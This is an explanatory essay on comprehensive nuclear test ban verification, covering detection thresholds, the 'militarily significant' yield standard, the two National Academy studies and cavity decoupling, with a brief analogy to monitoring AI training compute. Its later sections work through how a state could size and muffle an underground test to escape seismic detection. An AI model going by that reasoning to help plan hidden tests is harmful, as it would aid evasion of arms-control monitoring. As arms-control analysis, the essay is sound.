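# Militarily significant yield: whether nuclear tests, or AI training runs, too small to detect are too small to matter

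## Nuclear tests, the test ban and the two Academy studies

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear weapon behaves or to prove that a design works. Governments have discussed banning such tests since the 1950s, and detecting small ones has been a problem from the start. The instruments that pick up distant explosions also pick up earthquakes, mine blasts and the ordinary noise of the ground, and below a certain size an explosion cannot be distinguished from these. Supporters of a ban therefore cannot promise that monitors will catch every test. They have to judge whether any test that monitors would miss could be militarily significant, meaning large enough to change what a state can do to its rivals.

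Monitors have missed nuclear tests before. The National Academy of Sciences report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) counts 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, a Soviet site in Kazakhstan, between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time, from stations thousands of kilometres away. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of recordings made in Central Asia became available, and researchers found in them 26 nuclear explosions that the distant stations had not revealed, most of them smaller than one kiloton. A test ban has to address both whether such tests can be detected and whether they matter.

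### Yield, and what a test is for

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, given in tons or kilotons (kt) of TNT. A kiloton once meant the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT; physicists now define it as a trillion calories, or 4.2 × 10¹² joules. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 13 kt, and the one that destroyed Nagasaki about 20 kt. Each bomb weighed roughly four tonnes.

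The United States used the Hiroshima weapon without testing it first. It did test the Nagasaki design, in New Mexico in July 1945, but the 2002 committee thought that a technically skilled state could now reproduce that design with some confidence without a full-scale test. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without testing and later dismantled them. So even a test ban that every state obeys does not stop a state from building a first crude bomb, though it can restrict what the state develops afterwards.

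Later advances are mostly about getting more yield from less weight. A simple fission weapon gets all its energy from splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. A boosted weapon adds a little fusion, the joining of light atoms, which makes the fission far more efficient. In a thermonuclear weapon, a first explosion, the primary, sets off a second stage, the secondary, in which fusion plays a much larger part. Weight matters because it limits how a weapon can be delivered. The Scud, the most common missile of 300 km range when the committee wrote, carries about one tonne, so a bomb as heavy as the one dropped on Hiroshima would have to travel by aircraft, ship, truck or train.

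These kinds of weapon also differ in how far a designer can trust them untested. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, a state new to nuclear weapons would face greater uncertainty with an untested boosted weapon than with a simple one, and could have very little confidence in an untested thermonuclear one. Tests supply that confidence, and the National Academy of Sciences found that most of the more than 1,000 tests the United States carried out up to September 1992 served to develop new designs. Others explored the physics of weapons or the effects of explosions. Few checked weapons already in the stockpile. In the last decade of testing there was one such test a year, and nearly all of these used newly built units.

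Other states tested less. The committee counted 715 Soviet tests, 215 French, and 45 each for Britain and China. India and Pakistan claimed six apiece, and North Korea first tested in 2006. The totals are high partly because developing a weapon usually takes a series of tests. Under a ban, a state that needed ten tests would have to avoid detection every time.

### From the first talks to the comprehensive ban

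Soviet and American scientists met in 1958 and 1959 to discuss the technical side of a complete test ban, starting with a conference of experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958. Their governments agreed only to a partial ban in 1963, which followed protests over what testing did to health and the environment. It outlawed tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests legal. All the nuclear-weapon states continued testing underground, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons. The 1963 treaty set up no monitoring system, and each side relied on its national technical means, the satellites, seismic stations and other tools that a state runs for itself.

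In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kt, more than eleven times the yield at Hiroshima. That limit was far above the smallest yield monitors could detect, so nobody worried much about missing an explosion of that size. The long dispute over the treaty was about how to estimate yield from seismic magnitude at each side's test site. A ban on all tests raises a different problem, because some tests may be too small to detect.

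Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, but the talks ended in August 1996 without one. The text went to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, and President Clinton signed it two weeks later (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, and US officials told the Senate that the negotiating record shows this to mean any nuclear yield above zero. Experiments that produce no yield remain legal, even when they involve plutonium or uranium. Under the treaty, then, no test is too small to matter, and a hidden explosion of one ton would be as much a violation as one of 100 kt. States have to judge for themselves what yield is significant when they decide whether to join a ban they can only partly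 check.

In October 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, all with nuclear weapons or reactors, have ratified it, and the United States is one of them. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), from the CTBTO, the treaty's provisional organisation in Vienna. Thirty years after its adoption, however, the treaty is still not in force. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, names the United States, Russia and China among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify it. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume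 testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both deny.

### How the monitoring works

A nuclear test can take place underground, under water, in the atmosphere or in space, and each environment suits different detection instruments. The treaty's own network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), has 321 planned stations: 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases (radionuclides), 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere (infrasound) and 11 that detect sound in the oceans (hydroacoustic). The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes all of it on to the member states.

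Most of the argument about hidden tests concerns underground explosions, because the National Academy of Sciences considered the underground environment the best suited both to cheating and to learning something useful from a test. Seismology is the main way to monitor that environment. Analysts first detect signals at separate stations, then group those that seem to come from the same event and estimate where and when it happened. They then have to identify the event and, if it was a nuclear explosion, attribute it to a state. They can tell explosions from earthquakes because an explosion is especially efficient at producing the fast compression waves that arrive first, while an earthquake puts more of its energy into the slower sideways waves. In its first five years, the trial version of the data centre listed about 50 events a day, and once or twice a year one was odd enough to need a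 special investigation.

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a large chemical blast makes similar waves. Radionuclides confirm that the explosion was nuclear, provided that some escape from the ground and drift to a station. Some satellites carry sensors for the characteristic flash of a nuclear explosion in the air or in space, and others photograph test sites, where drilling or fresh craters may be visible. These satellites are national technical means and are not part of the IMS. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) rated the American system above the international one, partly because it can concentrate on a few countries while the IMS has to cover the whole world evenly. But secrecy often prevents the United States from showing other governments what its own instruments recorded, so it needs the IMS as a source of evidence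 they can all use.

Once the treaty is in force, a member state will also be able to request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event, which can go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council agree. Until then, no inspectors can follow up on what the monitoring stations detect. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring effort.

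### The two studies

After the Senate rejected the treaty, the Clinton administration asked John Shalikashvili, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to find out why and whether senators might reconsider. In April 2000 he asked the National Academy of Sciences to help with the technical questions. The Academy appointed an eleven-member committee chaired by John Holdren, a science-policy professor at Harvard. Its members included the physicists Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, the seismologist Paul Richards, a retired admiral, and former directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee finished its draft in December 2000, but security and peer review took until June 2002, and the Academy published the study that July.

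Shalikashvili's request covered the three technical worries from the Senate debate: whether the United States could keep its own weapons safe and reliable without testing, how well monitors could detect tests, including deliberately hidden ones, and what other countries could gain from undetected tests or without testing at all. The committee did not have to judge whether the treaty as a whole served American interests, and the National Academy of Sciences stated that technical findings alone could not decide that.

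The second study had a similar origin. In 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would again seek the Senate's approval of the test ban. According to the arms-control specialist Pierce Corden, it asked the Academy for an update, which appeared on 30 March 2012. The Vice President's office and the White House science office made the formal request. Ellen Williams, then at the oil company BP, chaired a committee of nine, supported by a separate group of seismologists. The National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, gave the committee four subjects: the reliability of American weapons without testing, the state of detection, the commitments needed to sustain both, and the advances other countries might make through hidden tests compared with open tests at full yield.

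Garwin and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz sat on both committees, and Richards, a member of the first, served among the seismologists of the second. Because of this overlap, the update's agreement with the earlier study is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Both committees also used classified material, so outside readers can follow their reasoning but cannot check all of the evidence.

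The two Academy studies reached much the same conclusion about hidden tests, the first in an executive summary that the Arms Control Association reprinted in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, and the second in the findings of the National Research Council. They found that a state that kept its tests small enough to hide could not develop with confidence any kind of strategic weapon that it could not already build. Anything it did learn would add so little to existing threats that hidden tests would not leave the United States worse off under a ban than without one.

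### The argument in four steps

Behind those two sentences lies a chain of reasoning that neither committee invented but that both carried out in unusual detail:

1. Choose a standard. Someone has to decide which violations would matter. The usual American test is "effective verification", under which monitors must detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit.
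2. Find the largest test that a state could hide. This is the concealable yield: the largest explosion it could set off with a stated chance of escaping detection. The 2002 committee put the limit for underground tests at 1 or 2 kt.
3. Find what a test of that size would gain. The answer depends on who is testing, since a state with hundreds of tests behind it can learn things from a small explosion that a beginner cannot.
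4. Compare the alternatives. A ban with some cheating looks poor beside a ban that everyone obeys, but it may look good beside no ban at all.

The second step is a question for seismologists and the third is one for weapon designers. The argument is strongest when their answers leave a gap, so that the largest test a state can hide is smaller than the smallest one worth hiding. Whether such a gap exists depends on how nuclear weapons work and how well rock carries sound. Where the gap is narrow or missing, the case for a ban has to rely on the fourth step.

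An agreement to limit AI training would call for the same steps. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. Monitors of such an agreement would also miss some runs. A state or company's concealable compute is the largest run it could finish with a stated chance of not being caught. The question is whether runs that small are also too small to matter. Any answer for AI would need a date, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, whereas a kiloton is the same amount of energy in any year.

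## Deciding which violations matter

At the Senate hearings of October 1999, witnesses disagreed about how good the monitoring of a test ban had to be. The physicist Sidney Drell told senators that monitors would detect any testing that might undercut American security, and in time for the United States to act. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, objected that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while other states experimented up to the threshold of detection. In *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes (2000) reports both statements and argues that treaty opponents badly underrated the monitors. Better seismic data would not have settled the disagreement between Drell and Robinson, because Robinson, unlike Drell, could not accept any missed tests.

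### How good the monitoring has to be

Robinson's objection implies the strictest standard, that monitors should detect every violation. This standard matches the text of the treaty. Nobody has to guess which tests a rival would find useful, and a state that obeys the ban cannot fall behind one that cheats. But no monitoring system can meet it. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology can give absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. Willard Hannon of the same laboratory reached a milder conclusion in *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* (1985). He found that even extensive seismic networks inside the countries concerned would not identify every underground explosion, and that each nation would have to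 decide how much risk it could accept. Requiring monitors to detect every violation therefore in effect rules out a complete ban, whatever the data show.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, American intelligence agencies say they have high confidence in their monitoring when they expect to detect 90 percent of violations, medium confidence at 50 percent and low confidence at 10 percent. For a test ban, they apply these figures to tests of a chosen yield, whether or not a test of that size would matter militarily. The figures describe a network of instruments well, but someone still has to decide which yield to use.

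The usual American standard for verification comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation at the start of the talks, told senators considering the treaty that verification was effective if the United States would detect any Soviet move beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond effectively. The response would deny the Soviet Union the benefit of the violation.

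Nitze had already explained the reasoning in a December 1987 speech, now in the declassified file of the CIA's *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* (1988). He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he did not think a few hidden missiles would matter, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain the bases they needed without the United States noticing. The press report *INF TREATY SAFEGUARDS UNPRECEDENTED* quotes his testimony that without flight tests the Soviets themselves would come to doubt the missiles.

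Nitze's definition combines three conditions, and a monitoring system can meet one but fail another. One condition is that the violation is significant, which depends on what the violator could do with the result. A missile hidden in a shed is insignificant by Nitze's reasoning, because a usable force also needs many other things that are hard to hide.

Detection also has to come in time. This makes a test ban harder to judge than a missile treaty, because a government that can be made to destroy a hidden missile will still keep what its designers learned from a hidden test. Slow development helps. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) put the number of tests needed to certify even a modestly improved American warhead at about ten. If monitors catch the third or fourth test of such a series, the other side has time to react before any new weapon enters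 service. There is no such warning when a state wants only one piece of data from a single explosion.

The response also has to deny the violator its benefit, which no instrument can ensure. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, written before ratification, argued that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, letting the Soviets keep their gains. It warned that democratic governments may find it politically hard to act on a violation even after detecting it. Under the test ban, the United States could withdraw, citing its supreme national interests, and resume testing. Whether a president would do that over an ambiguous signal from a small explosion is a political question, and a better seismometer helps only by making the signal less ambiguous.

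When the Senate took up START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Secretary of State James Baker kept Nitze's definition but added that monitors should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to American security. His addition addresses a weakness in Nitze's version, which might excuse every small violation in a series because none matters alone. It is also less demanding than Robinson's standard, since monitors can miss a single small test and still notice a pattern of small tests.

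The United States defined effective verification of the test ban in terms of a rough yield. Sykes reports that in 1999 Fred Eimer described the goal, which a presidential directive had set. Monitors should be able to show with high confidence, across much but not all of the world, that an explosion of a few kilotons was nuclear and which state was responsible, even if that state had tried to muffle it.

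People often confuse this goal with the IMS's 1 kt figure. Negotiators designed the IMS to detect explosions of about 1 kt anywhere in the world, assuming nobody was trying to hide them. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) describes that yield as a baseline for designing a "cost-effective system". Cost was part of the reason for choosing it, and nobody presented it as a finding that smaller tests were harmless.

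### Why a ban with missed violations can be worth having

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects, made the fullest case for tolerating some undetected violations in its 1988 study of seismic monitoring. The debate then was about Soviet testing, and the treaty was eight years off. The Office rejected the idea that a treaty simply is or is not verifiable. How much verification people need depends on how much good they expect from the treaty, how much harm they fear from cheating and how likely they think cheating is, so two people who agree on every seismic measurement can still disagree about whether verification is good enough.

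The study compared a treaty to an agreement that each of two parties will stay on its own side of a river, which then freezes. If the water is deep and the far bank has nothing worth having, even fairly thick ice will keep people from crossing. If the water is shallow and the far bank holds something valuable, only very thin ice will stop them. Thinner ice stands for better monitoring, deeper water for a harsher penalty if caught, and the far bank for what a hidden test would gain. Better monitoring is therefore one of several ways to discourage cheating. A weakness in the argument is that one side has to guess how much the other wants to cross. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that governments that understand each other poorly will demand more verification than deterrence needs.

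On this view, a state might reasonably accept a complete ban, even knowing that monitors would miss some tests, if the political advantages outweighed the risk and minor undetected cheating would matter little. The study compared violations to offences in domestic law, which range from traffic tickets to felonies. It did not draw the line between minor and serious nuclear tests, which would require specifying a yield.

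### The yields that people have called significant

Weapon designers, scientists and politicians have proposed many such yields, and the table below gives the main ones. Several come from people quoted by von Hippel and colleagues or by Sykes, and one is from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence.

| Date | Who | Yield | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory | 5 to 10 kt | Tests below this could do little to improve America's strategic position, as opposed to maintaining it |
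| 1986 | Theodore Taylor, former weapon designer | About 1 kt | Boosted weapons with smaller yields would hardly be militarily attractive |
| 1986 | Richard Garwin, physicist | Close to zero | Only energy releases safe enough for an occupied building should stay legal |
| 1986 | Harold Brown, former Secretary of Defense | 5 kt | Endorsed as a legal limit |
| 1986 and 1987 | US House of Representatives | 1 kt | Proposed limit if the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring |
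| 1987 | Harold Brown | 1 to 2 kt, with a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kt | A legal limit he could support |
| 1987 | von Hippel and colleagues | 1 kt, with about one test a year at 5 to 15 kt | Would block most new designs but allow checks on existing weapons |
| 1995 | JASON | 0.5 kt | Tests below this would add only marginally to confidence in existing American weapons |
| 1999 | Richard Garwin | 5 kt | A fission weapon that a new nuclear state might want |
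| 1999 | Richard Garwin | 10 kt | Roughly what a state needs for real confidence in a thermonuclear design |
| 2000 | Sykes | A few kilotons and above, citing Garwin's 5 and 10 kt | Tests of military significance, which the American monitoring goal would cover |

The figures range from almost nothing to 15 kt, but much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Agnew was considering an advanced arsenal and distinguished improving it from maintaining it. Garwin's 5 kt figure applies to a newcomer that wants a simple weapon, and his 10 kt figure applies to thermonuclear weapons, which a newcomer is unlikely to attempt first. His near-zero figure from 1986 is a proposed legal limit, which is consistent with believing that tests of a few tons would gain a state very little.

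Whether a small test matters depends on its purpose as much as on which state conducts it. A small yield is often enough to test whether military equipment survives a nuclear explosion. Von Hippel and colleagues calculated that equipment 40 metres from a 1 kt explosion receives about the same intensity of radiation as equipment 500 metres from a 150 kt explosion. Checking whether an old warhead still works requires a larger yield. Nearly all the reliability problems they knew of concerned the primary, and a full test of an American primary typically gave less than 15 kt. A 1 kt limit would therefore allow most equipment tests but prevent the reliability tests.

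Their 1987 proposal tried to separate these purposes by banning tests above 1 kt, except for about one a year at 5 to 15 kt. The quota matched the one test a year, out of some 20, that the United States already used to check its stockpile, so those checks could continue at the same pace. A government could misuse the quota to develop something new, but a programme of ten tests would take a decade. They expected such misuse to bring only slow progress, on weapons of up to perhaps 30 kt.

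They also gave reasons to prefer a complete ban. Below 1 kt, states could keep developing exotic small weapons and exploring physics that would help them build larger ones if the treaty collapsed. Monitors would have to measure the yields of small explosions accurately, and poor measurements could lead to serious disputes over compliance.

### A limit that monitors can check, or a limit of zero

Governments that want to restrict testing can set the legal limit high enough that they can reliably detect any violation. The Office of Technology Assessment described a staged approach in which the parties would begin with a limit that seismic stations could check, run a monitoring network inside each country, and lower the limit as they learned how well the network worked. This appeals to people worried about secret cheating because anyone who broke the treaty should expect others to notice.

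But the study pointed out that such a procedure considers only seismology. Governments might want a higher limit, either to keep some kinds of testing or to avoid setting it just below the yields where especially significant tests begin. They might also want a lower one for political reasons. A limit chosen only because monitors can check it may permit the tests that matter most.

Any limit above zero requires monitors to measure explosions as well as identify them, and measurements have errors. For the 150 kt limit of 1974, the study estimated that a measured yield would have to reach about 180 or 190 kt before monitors could conclude that a violation had probably occurred. It compared this to a police officer ignoring a car doing 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. The two governments had agreed from the start that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

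The 1974 limit caused years of argument. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. American officials made only about half the correction that the data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1988 the two countries measured an American test together. The on-site method that the United States preferred gave 155 to 163 kt, which was over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kt.

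A limit of zero avoids this kind of quarrel, since any confirmed nuclear explosion breaks it, whatever its size. That was a practical advantage, but the CTBT's limit is zero mainly for diplomatic reasons. Hafemeister's *SUMMING UP* links it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. States without the weapons had long regarded an end to testing as part of what they were owed in return. At a conference in 1990, Mexico warned that continued testing would put the treaty's future beyond 1995 in grave doubt. In May 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely and adopted the goal of completing a test ban by 1996. That August, France and the United States announced they would seek a ban with no permitted yield. A small allowance for the five would have been hard to explain to states that had just given up nuclear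 weapons permanently.

JASON's finding about tests below 0.5 kt, which appeared in the same month, meant that the United States would lose little by giving up very small tests. Eight years earlier, von Hippel and colleagues had predicted that Garwin's near-zero limit would need either more public trust in other kinds of monitoring or wider acceptance that tiny tests gain little and that a complete ban carries moral force. By 1995 both ideas had become more widely accepted.

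The CTBT's ban on nuclear explosions of any size leaves a gap between what the treaty forbids and what the United States set out to verify. The treaty forbids even a one-ton explosion, while the American goal was to detect hidden tests of a few kilotons or more, thousands of times larger. In the best-monitored places, instruments can detect explosions far smaller than that, but some gap always remains because experiments with no nuclear yield are legal and use much of the same equipment as small tests.

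In 1999 newspapers reported that the CIA could not tell whether activity on two days that September at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, had involved nuclear explosions. Sykes notes that on one of those days Norwegian instruments were sensitive enough to show that any ordinary explosion was no larger than about one ton, and any explosion muffled in a large cavity no larger than about 15 tons. He considered such tests far too small to teach Russia anything it could not learn from legal experiments. The CIA's doubt barely mattered by Nitze's standard, but it was a failure of verification by the standard of zero, and it helped to put verification at the centre of the Senate debate.

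### Whether "militarily significant" can excuse anything

Critics of arms control have long suspected that "militarily significant" is a phrase for explaining away whatever monitors miss. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says treaty supporters wrongly assumed that violations were "irrelevant" because secret cheating brought no significant advantage. It replied that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25, a long-range missile that it regarded as a breach of an earlier arms treaty. The suspicion is reasonable, because if supporters first find out what monitors can detect and then call everything smaller harmless, the standard can never count against a treaty. The American goal of a few kilotons is open to this doubt because it is close to what Sykes thought monitors could achieve against muffled tests in Russia.

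Opponents of test bans have stretched the standard too. In the 1970s American officials thought they could estimate Soviet yields to within a factor of two. According to van der Vink and Paine, who favoured further limits on testing, the Nixon and Ford administrations judged this accurate enough, because the Soviets would gain less from any unnoticed violation of the 150 kt limit than they lost from the limit itself. Officials under Reagan argued that Soviet warheads had become smaller, so that a test of 300 to 450 kt could "no longer be dismissed" as having little military significance. This argument had some merit, because an illegal test of 300 kt reveals more about a 500 kt warhead than about one several times larger. But they also implied that the Soviets could count on such a test passing as legal. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300 kt explosion had less than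 one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or below, and that the chance of this happening three times in a row was about one in 64,000.

The same study noted that accuracy to within a factor of two had been adequate in 1974, but by 1988 the government was asking for a factor of 1.3. Many people believed it had chosen that figure because its favoured on-site method could reach it. The study proposed basing the standard on how much protection a country needs, and only then asking whether monitors can meet it. For nuclear tests, this means naming a yield and the weapon it would help to build. If Garwin's 10 kt is wrong, a weapon designer could show why, but a critic can't check a bare statement that missed tests are insignificant. Baker's condition also limits the use of that statement, since it requires monitors to look for repeated small violations.

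Past tests offer a further check, because states presumably tested at the yields they found useful. Ray Kidder, a former weapon designer at Livermore, plotted American tests from 1980 to 1984 by yield. Sykes notes that the highest peak lay between 7 and 20 kt and that only about 5 percent of the tests were below 1 kt, most of them to study the effects of explosions. This supports a figure of several kilotons and does not depend on what monitors can detect. But it is weaker evidence of how a cheat would behave, because American designers could then legally test up to 150 kt and had little reason to find out how much they could learn from explosions small enough to hide.

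## Working out the largest nuclear test that could be hidden

To hide an underground nuclear test, a state has to keep the test's seismic signal too weak for monitors to detect. Seismologists express that limit as a magnitude, but judging military significance requires a yield in kilotons. The 2012 National Research Council committee started with the magnitudes a network can detect, converted them to yields, reduced those to what a cautious tester would risk, and then increased them to allow for muffling. Its published figures cover the International Monitoring System (IMS) and openly available seismic stations but not the better, classified American system, so a state hiding from the United States might have to keep its tests smaller.

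### From magnitude to yield

Seismic magnitude (mb) measures the waves that an event sends through the Earth's interior. The scale is logarithmic, so waves ten times larger raise the magnitude by one. The committee's detection threshold is the magnitude at which a network has a 90 percent chance of recording an event at three or more stations, the number needed to estimate where it happened.

Tormod Kværna and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological organisation, mapped these thresholds for the main seismic stations of the IMS in late 2007, when 38 of the planned 50 were sending data. According to the National Research Council, the network could detect magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world and 3.4 in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. Completing the network would lower these thresholds by 0.1 or 0.2 in Asia, the Indian Ocean and much of Africa.

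For small explosions in hard rock, the committee converted magnitude to yield with this formula, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

mb = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

The constant 4.45 comes from tests in places such as eastern Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves well. It also applies to North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China. For places where the waves fade faster, such as Iran and much of Turkey, the committee used 4.05, which comes from tests in Nevada.

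The detection threshold for most of the northern continents is magnitude 3.4. Where waves travel well, log₁₀ Y is 3.4 − 4.45, or −1.05, so Y is 0.09 kt. Where they travel poorly, log₁₀ Y is −0.65 and Y is 0.22 kt. At any given magnitude, the yield is 2.5 times as large where waves travel poorly as where they travel well. At 3.8, the threshold for the whole world, the two yields are 0.22 and 0.56 kt. So if the explosion isn't muffled, the IMS can detect tests smaller than the 1 kt its designers aimed for, anywhere in the world.

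North Korea's first two tests offer a rough check on the formula. The 2006 test had a magnitude of 4.1, which converts to 0.45 kt, and American intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton. The 2009 test had a magnitude of 4.5, which converts to a little over 1 kt, but American intelligence estimated "a few kilotons". The National Research Council explains that the yields remain uncertain because North Korea has not released details such as how deep it buried the devices.

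Depth also affects how steeply magnitude rises with yield. Past tests above about 1 kt fit a formula that multiplies log₁₀ Y by 0.75, because testers buried bigger explosions deeper, where they pass less of their energy into seismic waves. Using 0.75 for a very small test would imply shallow burial, which the committee thought unlikely, so it used 1. With 0.75, a magnitude of 3.4 would correspond to about 40 tons instead of 90. The committee's choice therefore gives a higher estimate of the yield that could be hidden, which is the safer error for a study of what monitors might miss. But few tests below 1 kt are available to check this assumption.

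The formula also assumes hard rock, and explosions in soft rock make weaker signals. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of about 0.3 kt in a Ukrainian coal mine, and the yield estimated from the signal was about a third of that.

Detecting an event is easier than showing that it was a nuclear explosion. By a 2002 National Academy of Sciences rule of thumb, distant stations need a signal about half a magnitude unit stronger to identify an event than to detect it, which means about three times the yield. The difference is smaller or absent for nearby stations, because they record high-frequency waves that distinguish explosions from earthquakes. By 2012 seismologists expected the two thresholds to be similar in many regions, though they were less sure about places like the Middle East, where some of the useful waves die out quickly. The committee based its calculation on detection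 alone, reasoning that a state trying to hide a test doesn't want monitors to notice anything.

### The odds for the tester

The 90 percent detection threshold is too high a limit for a state planning to hide a test. In Asia, monitors would detect nine out of ten explosions of 90 tons, so a state that tested at that yield would very likely be caught. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, it would have to stay at or below the yield that monitors detect only 10 percent of the time.

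Kværna and Ringdal also mapped that level. In Asia, Europe and North Africa it is about magnitude 3.0, which converts to 0.035 kt where waves travel well and 0.09 kt where they travel poorly. The drop of 0.4 units means a yield 2.5 times smaller, which the National Research Council rounds to a factor of three. A fairly small reduction in yield therefore greatly lowers the odds of detection, but a tester who misjudges the signal by a factor of two or three can go from fairly safe to nearly certain to be detected.

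Each additional test lowers the chance that all of them go undetected. If each test has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, two tests have an 81 percent chance of both escaping and three have a 73 percent chance. Von Hippel and colleagues thought even a modestly improved American warhead would need ten tests, and the chance of hiding all ten is about 35 percent. A state that wanted a 90 percent chance of hiding all ten would need a chance of about 99 percent for each test, which would require a still smaller yield.

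These calculations assume that each test's chance of being detected is independent of the others, which is not quite right. If the monitoring of a region is worse than everyone believes, every test there is more likely to go undetected. But a series of tests at one site is easier to monitor. After North Korea's second test, seismologists compared its signals with those of the first and placed the two explosions within about two and a half kilometres of each other. Once analysts have a good recording of one explosion, they can also search later data for the same pattern of waves and find signals that would otherwise be lost in the noise.

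The committee judged that a government planning a secret test would accept at most a 10 percent risk of detection. This figure assumes a certain fear of exposure, which varies between governments. A state that needs only one test may accept a higher risk, and North Korea announced its tests because it wanted others to know about them. The figure also covers only seismic detection. Leaking radioactive gas, satellite photographs or people who talk could also reveal a test.

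### Muffling

Since 1959 the main worry about hidden tests has been decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then goes into raising the gas pressure in the cavity instead of crushing and melting rock, so the seismic waves are weaker. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the seismic signal. If the factor is 20, a 200-ton test looks like a 10-ton test.

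There is little evidence of how well a cavity muffles a nuclear test. In the Sterling test of 1966, the United States set off a 380-ton device in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The signal was equivalent to that of about 5.4 tons, a reduction by a factor of 70. In 1976 the Soviet Union tested 8 to 10 kt in a salt cavity at Azgir in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small to muffle that much energy fully, and it reduced the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Seismic stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly recognised it as a muffled test. The National Research Council also cites a small American test in 1985, but how much its cavity muffled the signal is unknown.

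No state is known to have tried a muffled nuclear test in hard rock, which is much more common than thick salt. The committee's factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock comes from chemical explosions, the largest of about 10 tons. Chemical explosives release their energy less densely than a nuclear device does, and seismologists don't know exactly how to apply the result to nuclear tests.

Sterling showed that a factor of 70 is possible for a test of less than half a kiloton in salt, but people have often applied that factor to any yield. Some have argued that a 70 kt test could pass for 1 kt and so go undetected. The seismologists who advised the committee called this "doubly false", because nobody could fully muffle 70 kt and the IMS would detect 1 kt with confidence.

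Computer models have not made up for the lack of tests. Just before Sterling, one calculation predicted a factor of about 125, but the test gave 72. Modellers later adjusted their programs to match Sterling, applied them to Azgir and got factors of 50 to 65, about four times the 12 to 15 that distant stations had measured. The salt around a real cavity may not behave like laboratory samples.

An error of that size could expose a test that a state expected to hide. Suppose a state wants its explosion to look like 35 tons, which monitors would detect only 10 percent of the time in much of Asia. It trusts a calculated factor of 50 and sets off 1,750 tons. If the real factor is 12, the explosion would look like about 146 tons. Monitors would detect even 90 tons nine times out of ten, so the state's risk of detection would be more than 90 percent instead of the 10 percent it planned for.

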